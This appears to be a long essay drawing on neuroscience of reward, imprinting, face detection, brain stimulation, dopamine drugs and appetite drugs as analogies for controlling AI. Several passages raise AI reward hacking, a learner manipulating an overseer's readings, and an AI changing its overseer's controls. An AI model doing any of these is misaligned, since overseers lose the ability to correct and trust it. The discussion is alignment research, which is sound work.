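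Experiments on incentive learning help distinguish these possibilities. In incentive learning, an animal has to experience a reward in a new bodily state before it acts on the reward's new value. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes compares with the salt study, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then disconnected both and tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty, in sessions with no lever or chain, pressed the lever much more.

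The lever training was evidently enough to teach rats that pressing led to sugar water. If the cortex could use the reward function to evaluate any outcome it imagined, the first group should have preferred the lever too. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state, so the difference isn't simply that salt is special.

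Byrnes thinks the main difference is timing. In the Michigan experiment the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. A rat that pressed a lever for sugar water still had to walk to a tray and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of specific bodily reactions fade rapidly with delay or distraction, whereas a general prediction of reward can spread back through many steps. The steering subsystem can immediately revalue a prediction of salt, but not a general prediction of reward, because that doesn't specify what the reward will be.

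A 1992 study by Balleine supports this. It happened to test the same rats on two actions, pressing a lever and opening the flap of the food tray, which is closer to the reward. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not go on to open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. The smell of food at the flap might explain the difference, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that experience in the new state mattered more for actions further from the reward.

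Byrnes also borrows an example from Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was near the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson had gagged on the second watermelon, even the thought of eating one much later would have made him nauseous, so some bodily predictions must reach further ahead, at least in people.

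A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is harder to explain. Rats newly short of salt pressed a lever more than usual, even though the drink was some steps away. But they pressed equally often whether the lever had previously given them salt water or plain water, as long as salt water had been available in the cage. Byrnes suggests that the cage made them expect salt, and that the steering subsystem then encouraged whatever they thought of doing, with pressing a lever an obvious choice. On this reading, the revalued prediction made the rats more active but did not direct them to the action that had produced salt.

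Byrnes admits that his framework allows other explanations. The Michigan rats may have eaten faintly salty food before while slightly short of sodium, and their learned values may have generalised from that. Something similar seems to have happened in a version of the thirst experiment that used weaker sugar water. Thirsty rats valued it at once, perhaps because it tasted like the water they had always drunk. Byrnes thinks this kind of generalisation is worth testing for the salt but less likely there, because the rats would have had to generalise from faintly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them dozens of times.

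### Dopamine responses to hunger, thirst and salt

The Michigan rats may have rushed to the lever without a burst of dopamine to prompt them. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats and found that sodium deficiency changed the response to the taste of salt without any prior experience. The response to a cue for salt developed only after extensive experience of salt as pleasant, and from then on it depended on whether the rat needed salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although the dopamine neurons' response to salt did depend on the body's sodium level.

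Aitken, Greenfield and Wassum (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens core dopamine signaling tracks the need-based motivational value*, got a different result with food. In eight rats, a full stomach reduced the dopamine response to cues for two foods the animals had only ever eaten while hungry. But fullness is not a new state for a rat. Dayan and Berridge note that animals may often be nearly full by the end of a long meal, so these rats could have generalised from other food.

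The immediate response to taste is easier to explain. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define reward by how much closer a food is expected to bring the body to its ideal state:

*reward = distance from the ideal now − expected distance after eating*

Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a salty taste suggests a gain of 3. For a rat at level 6, the distance falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. For a rat at 10, the distance rises from 0 to 3, so the same taste brings a reward of −3. The full model also rescales the distances. It gives salty tastes an innate starting value, so the simulated rat needs no experience of deficiency. But the value of an action changes only after the rat has taken it, so the model does not explain why real rats approach the lever.

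The rule also works only if taste reliably indicates what the food contains. Sodium-deficient rats drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt, probably because the nerve fibres that detect sodium also respond to lithium.

In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) tracked the dopamine response as sodium-deficient rats received salt. The response dropped sharply only after the rats had received enough sodium to make up for a typical loss, and just before they lost interest in the salt.

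Hunger and thirst have similarly specific effects. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. When 11 mice were thirsty, their dopamine neurons' combined response was 8.4 standard deviations to the water tone and 4.4 to the food tone. When the mice were hungry, it was 7.6 to the food tone and 4.6 to the water tone. Most individual neurons responded to both tones, so hunger and thirst mainly changed how strongly the same neurons responded.

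The team then activated hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the steering subsystem can adjust the dopamine response to a learned cue. It doesn't show that the adjustment works without experience, because the mice had trained while short of both food and water. It is also unknown how the hunger neurons affect the response. They have no direct connection to the ventral tegmental area, and they may act partly by changing how the cortex processes food cues.

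Bodily state also affects what an animal learns through dopamine. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, gave thirsty mice water for five minutes. About 22% of the recorded dopamine neurons became active as the mice licked, and 39% became active in a second wave that began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone. A salty drink that dehydrated the mice produced no second wave. Silencing certain neurons in the hypothalamus blocked the delayed response to water. Activating thirst neurons elsewhere in the brain had little effect by itself but increased the dopamine response to water. Mice normally learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, but not if the team silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. Here the steering subsystem could evaluate the drink's effect from the state of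 the blood, without relying on the learner's predictions.

### Control that depends on reading the learner

According to the third premise of the hopeful argument, the steering subsystem's signal reliably shapes the cortex. If Byrnes is right about the salt experiment, some of the steering subsystem's influence doesn't come from shaping the cortex. It can change what an animal wants after the learning is over, and the change applies at once to any cue that makes the animal expect salt. An overseer with this ability could correct a trained system without preparing it for every situation in advance.

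This kind of control needs information from the learner. The steering subsystem could respond to the lever only because a learned circuit had translated it into a prediction of salt. People overseeing an AI would likewise need a way to read what the system expects to happen, in terms they can evaluate. In 2020 Byrnes suggested training a separate program to recognise such expectations in an AI's internal activity, then rewarding the AI according to what the program found, though he didn't know whether this was a good idea. Developers can already change a language model's behaviour without retraining by giving it new instructions, but that relies on the model to interpret and follow them.

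The thirsty rats that ignored the sugar-water lever suggest that the brain's method is limited. They knew what the lever did, and they presumably had an innate rule that made drinking rewarding when they were thirsty, but the lever did not trigger a prediction that the rule could act on. With a capable AI, people would worry most about plans with distant consequences, and those are the kind of plans this method handles worst in rats.

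The readings can also be wrong because the learner has manipulated them. Many people can cry on demand, and Byrnes thinks they do it by tricking their own Thought Assessors.

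## Chicks and newborn infants: how a crude innate detector trains a better learned one

In the salt experiment, an innate circuit in the steering subsystem could check whether a prediction of salt came true, because salt acts on particular nerve fibres in the tongue and the genes can specify where those fibres lead. The steering subsystem often lacks this advantage, since no receptor responds to things like mothers, friends or death.

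In 2022, Alex Turner compared this difficulty to one facing engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which of its circuits will hold that concept, or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner argued that if the cortex starts out random, the genes likewise can't lay down a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and then produces fear. He thought they also couldn't build detectors for thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status. Like Byrnes, he allowed that the genes can reach the senses directly, so evolution could connect a simple detector of cute faces to the eyes and have it trigger a reward.

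Turner considered the objection that people may learn similar concepts in similar parts of the brain, which would let genes target a concept by its location. He replied that people born blind develop a very different layout and still care about others. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) weakens this reply. It reports that the visual areas of people born blind keep their basic map, and that parts of the temporal lobe still specialise in categories such as faces. But a face region contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and its location doesn't reveal which of them represent a particular person.

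In 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at between 3% and 8%, but in October 2024 he raised it to 30%. He did so because a new technique called gradient routing had shown that a training process can confine some of what a network learns to a chosen part of it. Nobody knows whether the genome does anything similar. If it doesn't, innate drives need an indirect route to learned concepts, and the best-studied candidate comes from young birds.

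### A rough preference and a precise memory

In filial imprinting, a chick or duckling becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, usually a parent, and then follows it. Douglas Spalding described this in the nineteenth century, and Konrad Lorenz made it famous. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), the young bird learns the object's features simply by being near it.

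Patrick Bateson, Gabriel Horn and Mark Johnson studied imprinting in Cambridge. In the standard experiment, a chick watches either a rotating box lit red from inside or a rotating blue cylinder, and later chooses between them. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach movements that go towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means it approached only the familiar object. McCabe (2026) recounts in *Filial Imprinting* that 15 minutes with one of these objects can produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

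Newly hatched chicks also have an untrained preference for a model of a jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, and they respond mainly to its head and neck. The preference is crude, since they will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. It doesn't appear if the chicks sit undisturbed in a dark incubator, but the mild stress of handling brings it out. Later work, much of it by Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues, found other innate preferences. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) lists the colour red, objects that start moving by themselves, and dots that move like the joints of an animal.

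The innate preference and the learned one depend on different mechanisms. A toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the preference for the jungle fowl intact. Chicks fail to imprint without a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium. The memory that this region supports is much more exact than the innate preference, which doesn't distinguish a hen from a polecat. After 200 minutes with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another individual that they had never seen, but not if researchers had removed the region beforehand.

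In Horn and Johnson's two-process theory, the innate preference draws the chick towards animals, and imprinting then records the features of whichever animal it stays near. Bateson added an explanation of how the record becomes so detailed. Soon after learning an object, a chick goes through a period of preferring slightly different ones, which would lead it to look at its mother from new angles. Chicks also seem to combine the different views. Chicks that had seen two views of a model hen alternate rapidly later took longer to learn to tell the views apart than chicks that had seen them alternate slowly, perhaps because the first group had learned both as views of one hen.

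### Newborn infants, and monkeys that never saw a face

Johnson and the psychologist John Morton extended the theory to people in 1991. They called the innate process Conspec and the learning process Conlern. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes Conspec as a detector beneath the cortex that responds to the coarse layout of a face and guides the cortex as it learns about faces. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) points out that newborns turn towards face-like patterns immediately after birth, when the cortex is still immature. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) adds that newborns like any top-heavy pattern, such as a triangle standing on its point, but by three months prefer only faces. A learned recogniser taking over from a crude detector would produce this change.

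Other researchers doubt that newborns have a face detector at all, and attribute the preference to general visual biases, including one towards patterns with more elements in the upper half. The hopeful argument depends less on the bias's origin than on its effect. In an ordinary home, the top-heavy patterns an infant sees are mostly faces, so a general bias could direct the cortex's learning about as well as a specialised one.

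*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) posed a more serious challenge. Laboratory staff wore welders' masks while raising three macaques from birth. They played with the macaques several times a day, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. Brain scans of four normally raised monkeys showed several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. In the three face-deprived monkeys, these patches were weak, inconsistent or absent, although the regions for hands, bodies and scenes were in the usual places. Their hand regions were, if anything, larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the normally raised monkeys. When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

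The cortex therefore needs exposure to faces to develop or keep its face patches. Arcaro and colleagues also concluded that looking at faces isn't innate. They argued that monkeys learn to do it because faces regularly come with things that matter to an infant. But to keep the deprivation intact, they showed the monkeys no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old. Human infants no longer prefer top-heavy patterns by that age, so the test may have come too late to detect a similar early preference in monkeys. The team replies that a preference that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from a learned one.

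An earlier experiment by Sugita seemed to show the opposite. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) reports that Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred them, whether monkey or human, and later favoured whichever kind they had been shown. But Arcaro and colleagues noted that the deprived animals' preference for faces over objects wasn't statistically significant. That removes a piece of evidence for an innate preference, though a non-significant result from a few animals is poor evidence against one. The 2024 paper also cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques that supports an early, coarse sense of what a face looks like.

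The two sides have since moved closer. Arcaro and Livingstone accept that newborn primates look longer at face-like images. Livingstone has also endorsed the general idea that processes beneath the cortex drive early face-looking, but rejects an innate template of a face. In their account, the visual cortex has a map of visual space from birth, and the part that handles the centre of gaze favours small, curved shapes. Faces are curved, and infants look straight at them, so that part of the map comes to specialise in faces. The face regions of monkeys in the masked group never became as strong as those of normally raised animals, even after the monkeys began seeing faces.

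### Looking for the detector in the midbrain

The innate detector is usually thought to be the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the gaze. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons there in monkeys, and 216 responded to pictures. These responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and more slowly to photographs of faces. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes similarly describes the supposed face detector in people as a detector of three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which faces happen to set off. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that this system is innate.

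*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the preference in a stricter experiment. Two adult macaques viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects, with the categories matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Neurons in the colliculus began to favour faces within 50 milliseconds, while comparable regions of the cortex take 80 to 100. Using the neurons' activity, a computer program could tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy after 60 milliseconds, but in the same early period it could tell upright faces from upside-down ones with only 59% accuracy. The first response is therefore fast and coarse, as the two-process theory requires.

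The team then used a drug to silence the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The direct nerve fibres from the eyes to the colliculus still worked, but the colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. So in adult monkeys, the face signal seems to reach the colliculus through the cortex. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's claim that the steering subsystem has its own access to the senses.

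This may not rule out an innate detector. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the first stage of visual cortex, using little more than filters for edges, and found that its output also separated faces from other pictures about 80% of the time. So a detector could work from early visual signals whose map is already in place at birth, without sophisticated learned concepts. But the team trained the model's final step on labelled pictures, so although the information is available, we don't know whether genes could set up the connections that extract it. Nobody has repeated the silencing experiment in newborns, where the direct route from the eyes might matter more.

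The colliculus may also distinguish between facial expressions. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found two largely separate groups of neurons, one that quickly responded more strongly to threatening expressions and one that responded more strongly to fearful expressions after a delay.

### How the learner gets ahead of its teacher

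Byrnes's Thought Assessors extend a simpler circuit that could turn a crude detector into a good one. This circuit, which he calls a short-term predictor, learns to send a signal a fraction of a second before it would otherwise arrive. For example, a golfer might often hear someone shout "Fore!" and get hit in the face half a second later. The blow sets off an innate flinch. The predictor receives a copy of that flinch signal and, like a Thought Assessor, strengthens the connections that help it predict the signal, which here are those active about 0.3 seconds earlier. Before long, the shout alone makes the golfer flinch.

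The innate part of this arrangement can be very simple, because it only has to recognise the right answer after the event. The flinch signal also helps the learner more than a reward would, because it shows what the learner should have done.

Applied to a young animal and its mother, the process would go as follows.

1. An innate detector fires when something roughly the right shape, or moving in the right way, comes into view.
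2. The detector triggers an innate reaction, such as turning towards the object, and sends the same signal to a predictor.
3. The predictor strengthens its connections to the learned visual patterns that were active just before.
4. The learned pattern for the mother then sets off the predictor by itself. This happens before the detector responds, and also when the detector would have missed her, for example when she has her back turned.
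5. The predictor takes control of the reaction as the animal grows up, and the detector loses influence.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, arrived at much the same idea in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), where he calls it "correlation-guided proxy matching". The proxy is the innate detector. It and the better detector learned in the cortex tend to fire at the same moments, and that correlation is enough to connect them, so the genes don't need to specify where in the cortex the learned one will form. Cannell thinks this is why the brain still has a second, older set of sensory systems even in people, who rely on the cortex for nearly all of their seeing. Byrnes, in his commentary on Cannell, calls the idea "very much on the right track".

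A learner can do better than the detector that trains it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chick's learned visual system already has separate patterns for its mother, for leaves and shadows, and for a polecat. The predictor learns how often the detector fires with each pattern, and responds to a pattern if the detector fires with it more than half the time.

| What the chick sees | Glimpses | Times the detector fires | Rate the predictor learns | Times the trained predictor responds |
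|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mother | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| Leaves and shadows | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0 |
| A polecat | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 |

The detector is right on 78 of the 100 glimpses, including those where it correctly stays silent, and the predictor is right on 90. The predictor recognizes the mother in the ten glimpses the detector missed and avoids its four false alarms over leaves, because those errors were scattered and averaged out during learning. But it does worse on the polecat, which the detector ignored twice, because it has learned to classify polecats as mothers and responds every time. A learner can therefore correct its supervisor's random errors, but it copies the consistent ones and makes them more often than the supervisor did.

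In a discussion with Byrnes, Cannell doubted that a program could learn to recognise cats well from the labels of a poor cat detector alone. He suggested that the learner must also use its own knowledge of what sorts of things exist, and accept only examples that are labelled "cat" and are close to something it has already learned to picture. Such knowledge is an unstated assumption in the table, since the chick had a pattern for its mother before the detector picked that pattern out.

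Of the brain's methods of control, this one is closest to a student surpassing its supervisor, the effect that OpenAI has tried to produce with artificial networks. The supervisor and the student do the same job, recognising a parent or a face, and the student becomes better at it by learning from the supervisor's rough answers. The hypothalamus, by contrast, rewards eating but doesn't do the cortex's job of finding a restaurant.

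But nobody has observed the whole sequence in one animal, and imprinting doesn't fit it perfectly. Chicks imprint on a blue cylinder, which has no head or neck, so the hen detector can't be what marks an object as worth following. In the two-process theory, the detector directs the chick's attention, and the chick then learns through exposure. Byrnes and Cannell need the detector to also provide the signal that trains the learned detector. Byrnes has suggested, without much confidence, that the colliculus sends this signal to a predictor in the amygdala. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (2019) reports that part of the amygdala responds to a natural social stimulus in chicks with no previous visual experience. An innate signal from the midbrain would explain this, but so would a detector in the amygdala itself.

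A computer demonstration has shown that simple cues can supply useful answers. According to Marblestone in *Asterisk*, Shimon Ullman and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that infants begin by detecting when one object makes another move, and label the mover as a hand. A system that can find hands, and has an innate face detector to draw attention to the eyes, can then work out where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands. The face-deprived monkeys' interest in hands would make sense on this account, since they saw gloved hands feeding them and moving their toys.

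### When the first object is the wrong one

Lorenz's goslings followed him around because he was there when they hatched. Cannell thinks proxy matching should be expected to fail in cases like this. The brain has to match the innate detector to its learned counterpart during a limited period early in life, and it will do so correctly only if the animal's surroundings resemble those of its ancestors.

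Chicks imprint during a period of a few days, which even thyroid hormone treatment can't extend past about ten days after hatching. A mistake made in that time isn't always permanent. McCabe describes chicks that spent either 15 or 60 minutes with one object and met a second object the next day. Meeting the second object weakened their preference for the first, but less so in chicks that had trained for longer. Living with other chicks also makes a box or cylinder less attractive. With enough exposure, though, imprinting can affect behaviour at least until the start of adulthood.

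The learning can also fail even when the object is right. In one experiment, chicks that could rest in the dark from five to eleven hours after training began had an average preference score of 85 at the end. A wheel kept disturbing other chicks, which got the same chance to rest six hours later. Their average score was 56, close to no preference.

A version of this problem arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) considers infants who see only masked faces in their first two months, for instance during a long hospital stay. On the two-process theory, they should still turn towards the masked faces, because the eyes are visible. The innate detector would be working properly, but the cortex would learn the wrong things about faces because it would see none with mouths.

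Cannell thinks the learned recogniser should eventually replace the detector completely, since it is better in every respect. But then nothing remains to correct a recogniser that has learned the wrong thing. This could evolve in chicks because a hen is usually sitting on the egg when it hatches. According to the third premise of the hopeful argument, the steering signal produces much the same wants in nearly everyone, but in chicks a good part of that reliability comes from hatching under a hen.

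For AI, Cannell proposes controlling the surroundings too, by raising systems in simulated worlds. The systems would learn to model what others want, and a proxy would connect those models to the systems' own goals. Byrnes asked him whether anyone could write a program today that would compute such a proxy during a walk around a real town. Cannell instead offered two lines of research. One is to work out which facial and vocal cues the brain uses for empathy. The other is to find the relevant circuits inside one trained AI and use them as the proxy for the next.

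## Brain stimulation, dopamine drugs and appetite drugs: where the steering fails

Everyday life gives considerable support to the hopeful argument's third premise, that the steering signal reliably shapes the cortex. Almost everyone eats when hungry, pulls back from a flame, learns a language and becomes attached to whoever raises them.

People born unable to feel pain show that a healthy cortex learns to protect the body less well without the pain signal. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, because a mutation in one gene stopped their nerves from sending the signal. Their intelligence was normal, but all of them had bitten and injured their lips or tongues, and most had broken or infected bones. Another boy from these families, who used to put knives through his arms for a street audience, died at about 14 after jumping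 off a roof.

Language and attachment depend on more than an innate signal. Byrnes suggested in 2020 that children learn to speak because a circuit beneath the cortex marks speech sounds as important, and pointed out that this almost always works. A detector for speech sounds can't be the whole explanation, because deaf children who grow up among signers learn a sign language just as readily. To form an attachment, a child also needs someone to become attached to. When researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned children from orphanages to foster families or ordinary institutional care, about half of the fostered children later had a secure attachment, compared with fewer than one in five of the others.

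Byrnes also cautioned in 2020 against drawing much from such successes. An engineer would need to choose a goal in advance and have the learner reliably pursue it. Byrnes didn't know whether that was possible, and he didn't think people and animals were strong evidence either way. His caution is justified, because any list of the wants that people share is made after seeing how people turned out. The list shows that similar brains in similar surroundings develop similarly, but not that anyone could have chosen the result beforehand.

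### Rats that pressed a lever for current

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University were using electrodes in rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. Olds sent a weak current through it whenever the rat went to a certain corner of its box, and the rat kept coming back. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces his account from 1956. He could lead the rat to another corner within five minutes by rewarding each step in the right direction with current. He then withheld food for a day and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. He applied the current when the rat was halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, where it stopped and never went on to the food.

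In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. Stimulating a given spot was rewarding if the rat pressed more while the lever worked than when it didn't, and unpleasant if it pressed less.

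Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Of 76 electrodes placed more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 delivered current that rats sought and 11 delivered current that they avoided. The fastest rats pressed the lever up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, accepting stronger shocks to their feet than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would accept to reach food.

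The rats could still learn. In a maze that led to the current, their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, so they remembered the route overnight and ran it before receiving any current that day. They had learned from the signal, but it no longer had anything to do with food, water or safety. This supports the premise in one way, because activity in a small part of the brain can direct a whole animal. But the animal will also follow the signal when something other than the steering subsystem controls it. AI researchers call the corresponding behaviour in their programs reward hacking.

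The rats' bodily needs still had some influence on how often they pressed the lever. Hunger increased pressing at some electrode sites, and testosterone increased it at others. One castrated rat pressed only when injections had given it enough testosterone. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain could also become sated. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when the lever was always available.

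Olds's electrodes activated everything within at least half a millimetre, so his experiments can't identify the neurons responsible. In the later experiments, mice came to prefer a water port where light stimulated the branches of their dopamine neurons, which is better evidence that dopamine can produce this effect.

### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's drugs

Doctors have accidentally altered the same signal in people while treating Parkinson's disease. The disease kills dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which makes movement slow and stiff. Treatments include levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

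The largest survey, the DOMINION study, covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly chose patients with scheduled appointments and interviewed them about current problems. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* gives the rates.

| Disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
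|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one of the four | 17% | 7% |

The rate was 7% among patients who took levodopa without an agonist, 14% among those who took an agonist without levodopa, and 18% among those who took both. Patients aged 65 or under were at higher risk whatever they took, so this comparison could mislead if doctors gave agonists mainly to younger people. After allowing for age and other factors, the researchers still found that agonists multiplied the odds of a disorder by 2.76. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes one of the agonists, paid for the study.

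A one-time survey can't show that the drug came before the disorder, so Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, interviewed 411 patients annually for up to five years. They estimated that 46% of the 306 patients who had no disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% for those who never had. The 12.4% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 5% to 30%, because only 55 patients in the whole study had never taken an agonist. Disorders were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and they gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking the drug.

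Parkinson's disease itself is a less likely cause. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* cites a study in which 18 of 103 untreated patients (17.5%) screened positive on questionnaires, about the same share as healthy people. None of the 18 met the full criteria for a disorder, so the 17.5% isn't comparable with the 17% in the DOMINION study.

One explanation for the effect of agonists is that they interfere with learning from disappointment, which depends on a dip in dopamine. An agonist stimulates dopamine receptors whether or not the neurons fire, so it can hide part of the dip.

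A simple gamble shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that each bet brings a gain of 3 one time in five and a loss of 1 otherwise. The average result is −0.2, and an ordinary learner's prediction V settles there. If a drug hides half of every bad surprise, the prediction settles where

*0.2 × (3 − V) = ½ × 0.8 × (V + 1)*

which gives V ≈ 0.33. The gambler has learned that a losing bet is worth making. This is the same calculation that produces an optimistic channel in distributional learning, except that a drug has caused the optimism.

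In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found some support for this in people. Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones while taking their dopamine medication, and better from bad outcomes while off it. But the explanation can't be complete, since most patients on agonists don't have a disorder at any given time. In the DOMINION study, patients with a family history of gambling problems had roughly double the odds of a disorder, so a false signal's effect depends partly on what the person was like before.

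Affected patients often fail to report the change. MDedge also describes a study of 165 patients in which the neurologist Howard Weiss diagnosed a current or past disorder in 23. Doctors had previously identified only 10 of these cases, and in 12 cases a relative supplied the crucial information. One man told his doctor that he didn't gamble and so had no reason to go to the racetrack, although his daughter had reported that he was spending large sums there. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, published in 2026, also notes that patients tend to under-report these problems.

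Most of these patients were in their sixties and had decades of settled habits. If a drug can still give them new wants, a good upbringing isn't enough to steer a person for life. The reward signal has to stay accurate for as long as the person keeps learning from it.

### Refusing food

A person can also act against an accurate hunger signal. In 1981, 23 Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland refused food to demand status as political prisoners. Ten died after 46 to 73 days. Some of the others survived because their relatives let doctors treat them once they were unconscious.

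Doctors who have treated hunger strikers report that hunger usually fades after the first few days, so the prisoners weren't resisting it at full strength for two months. But they had to get through those first days with food in front of them, and later endure weakness, nausea and failing sight. These signals from the steering subsystem are among the oldest and most important to survival, and the prisoners kept to their plans despite them.

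Byrnes holds that every desire comes directly or indirectly from innate rewards, so on his view the strikers' cortex wasn't rebelling against the steering subsystem. The prisoners cared about their comrades' respect, hated being treated as common criminals, and were loyal to a cause. These feelings plausibly come from innate social drives. If so, the strikers followed some of their drives at the expense of another, much as a parent goes without sleep to look after a sick child.

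This is probably right, but it makes the premise harder to test, because if every act counts as obeying some drive, no act can be evidence against reliable steering. A more informative question is whether a particular drive produces its own result when other motives oppose it. Hunger usually does, but it didn't in these ten men. Similarly, if an AI given several goals abandoned the most important one, its overseer would not be much reassured that it was pursuing another.

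### Drugs that reduce hunger

A hunger striker disregards appetite signals, but drugs can now change the signals themselves. The gut releases a hormone called GLP-1 after a meal, and some neurons in the brainstem also make it. GLP-1 helps produce the feeling of fullness, and the body breaks it down within minutes. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics the hormone but stays in the blood for weeks. In rodents, it reaches parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem where the blood-brain barrier is leaky, and it acts on neurons there that control eating.

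The main trial of semaglutide for weight loss, STEP 1, enrolled 1,961 adults without diabetes who were obese, or were overweight and had a related illness. The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of them to a weekly injection of semaglutide and the rest to a placebo, and neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was getting which. Everyone also received advice on diet and exercise. John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 that after 68 weeks, average weight had fallen by 14.9% in the semaglutide group and by 2.4% in the placebo group. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the trial.

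People in the placebo group had volunteered to lose weight and had regular counselling to help them plan for it, but their appetite signals stayed the same, and on average they lost only a small fraction of what the drug group lost. In a smaller study, 30 people with obesity who could eat as much as they liked ate about 24% less on semaglutide and reported fewer cravings. When researchers followed some of the STEP 1 participants for a year after treatment ended, those who had taken semaglutide regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost, so the drug had suppressed their appetite without lastingly changing how they ate.

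These results are good evidence that the steering subsystem strongly influences eating. They are also evidence that the learner can weaken that influence. No single cortex could have done this, but chemists, physiologists and doctors together worked out which signal makes people stop eating and manufactured a longer-lasting version, which each patient chooses to take.

As with the hunger strikers, the motive probably comes from other drives. People take semaglutide to avoid illness, to move more easily or to look better to others, so one set of innate drives has in effect led them to weaken another. The hunger strikers' appetite would have returned to normal once they were eating again, but semaglutide changes the innate reward function for as long as a person takes it. Part of the dispute over applying the brain's example to AI is whether a highly capable AI would change its overseer's controls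 in the same way.

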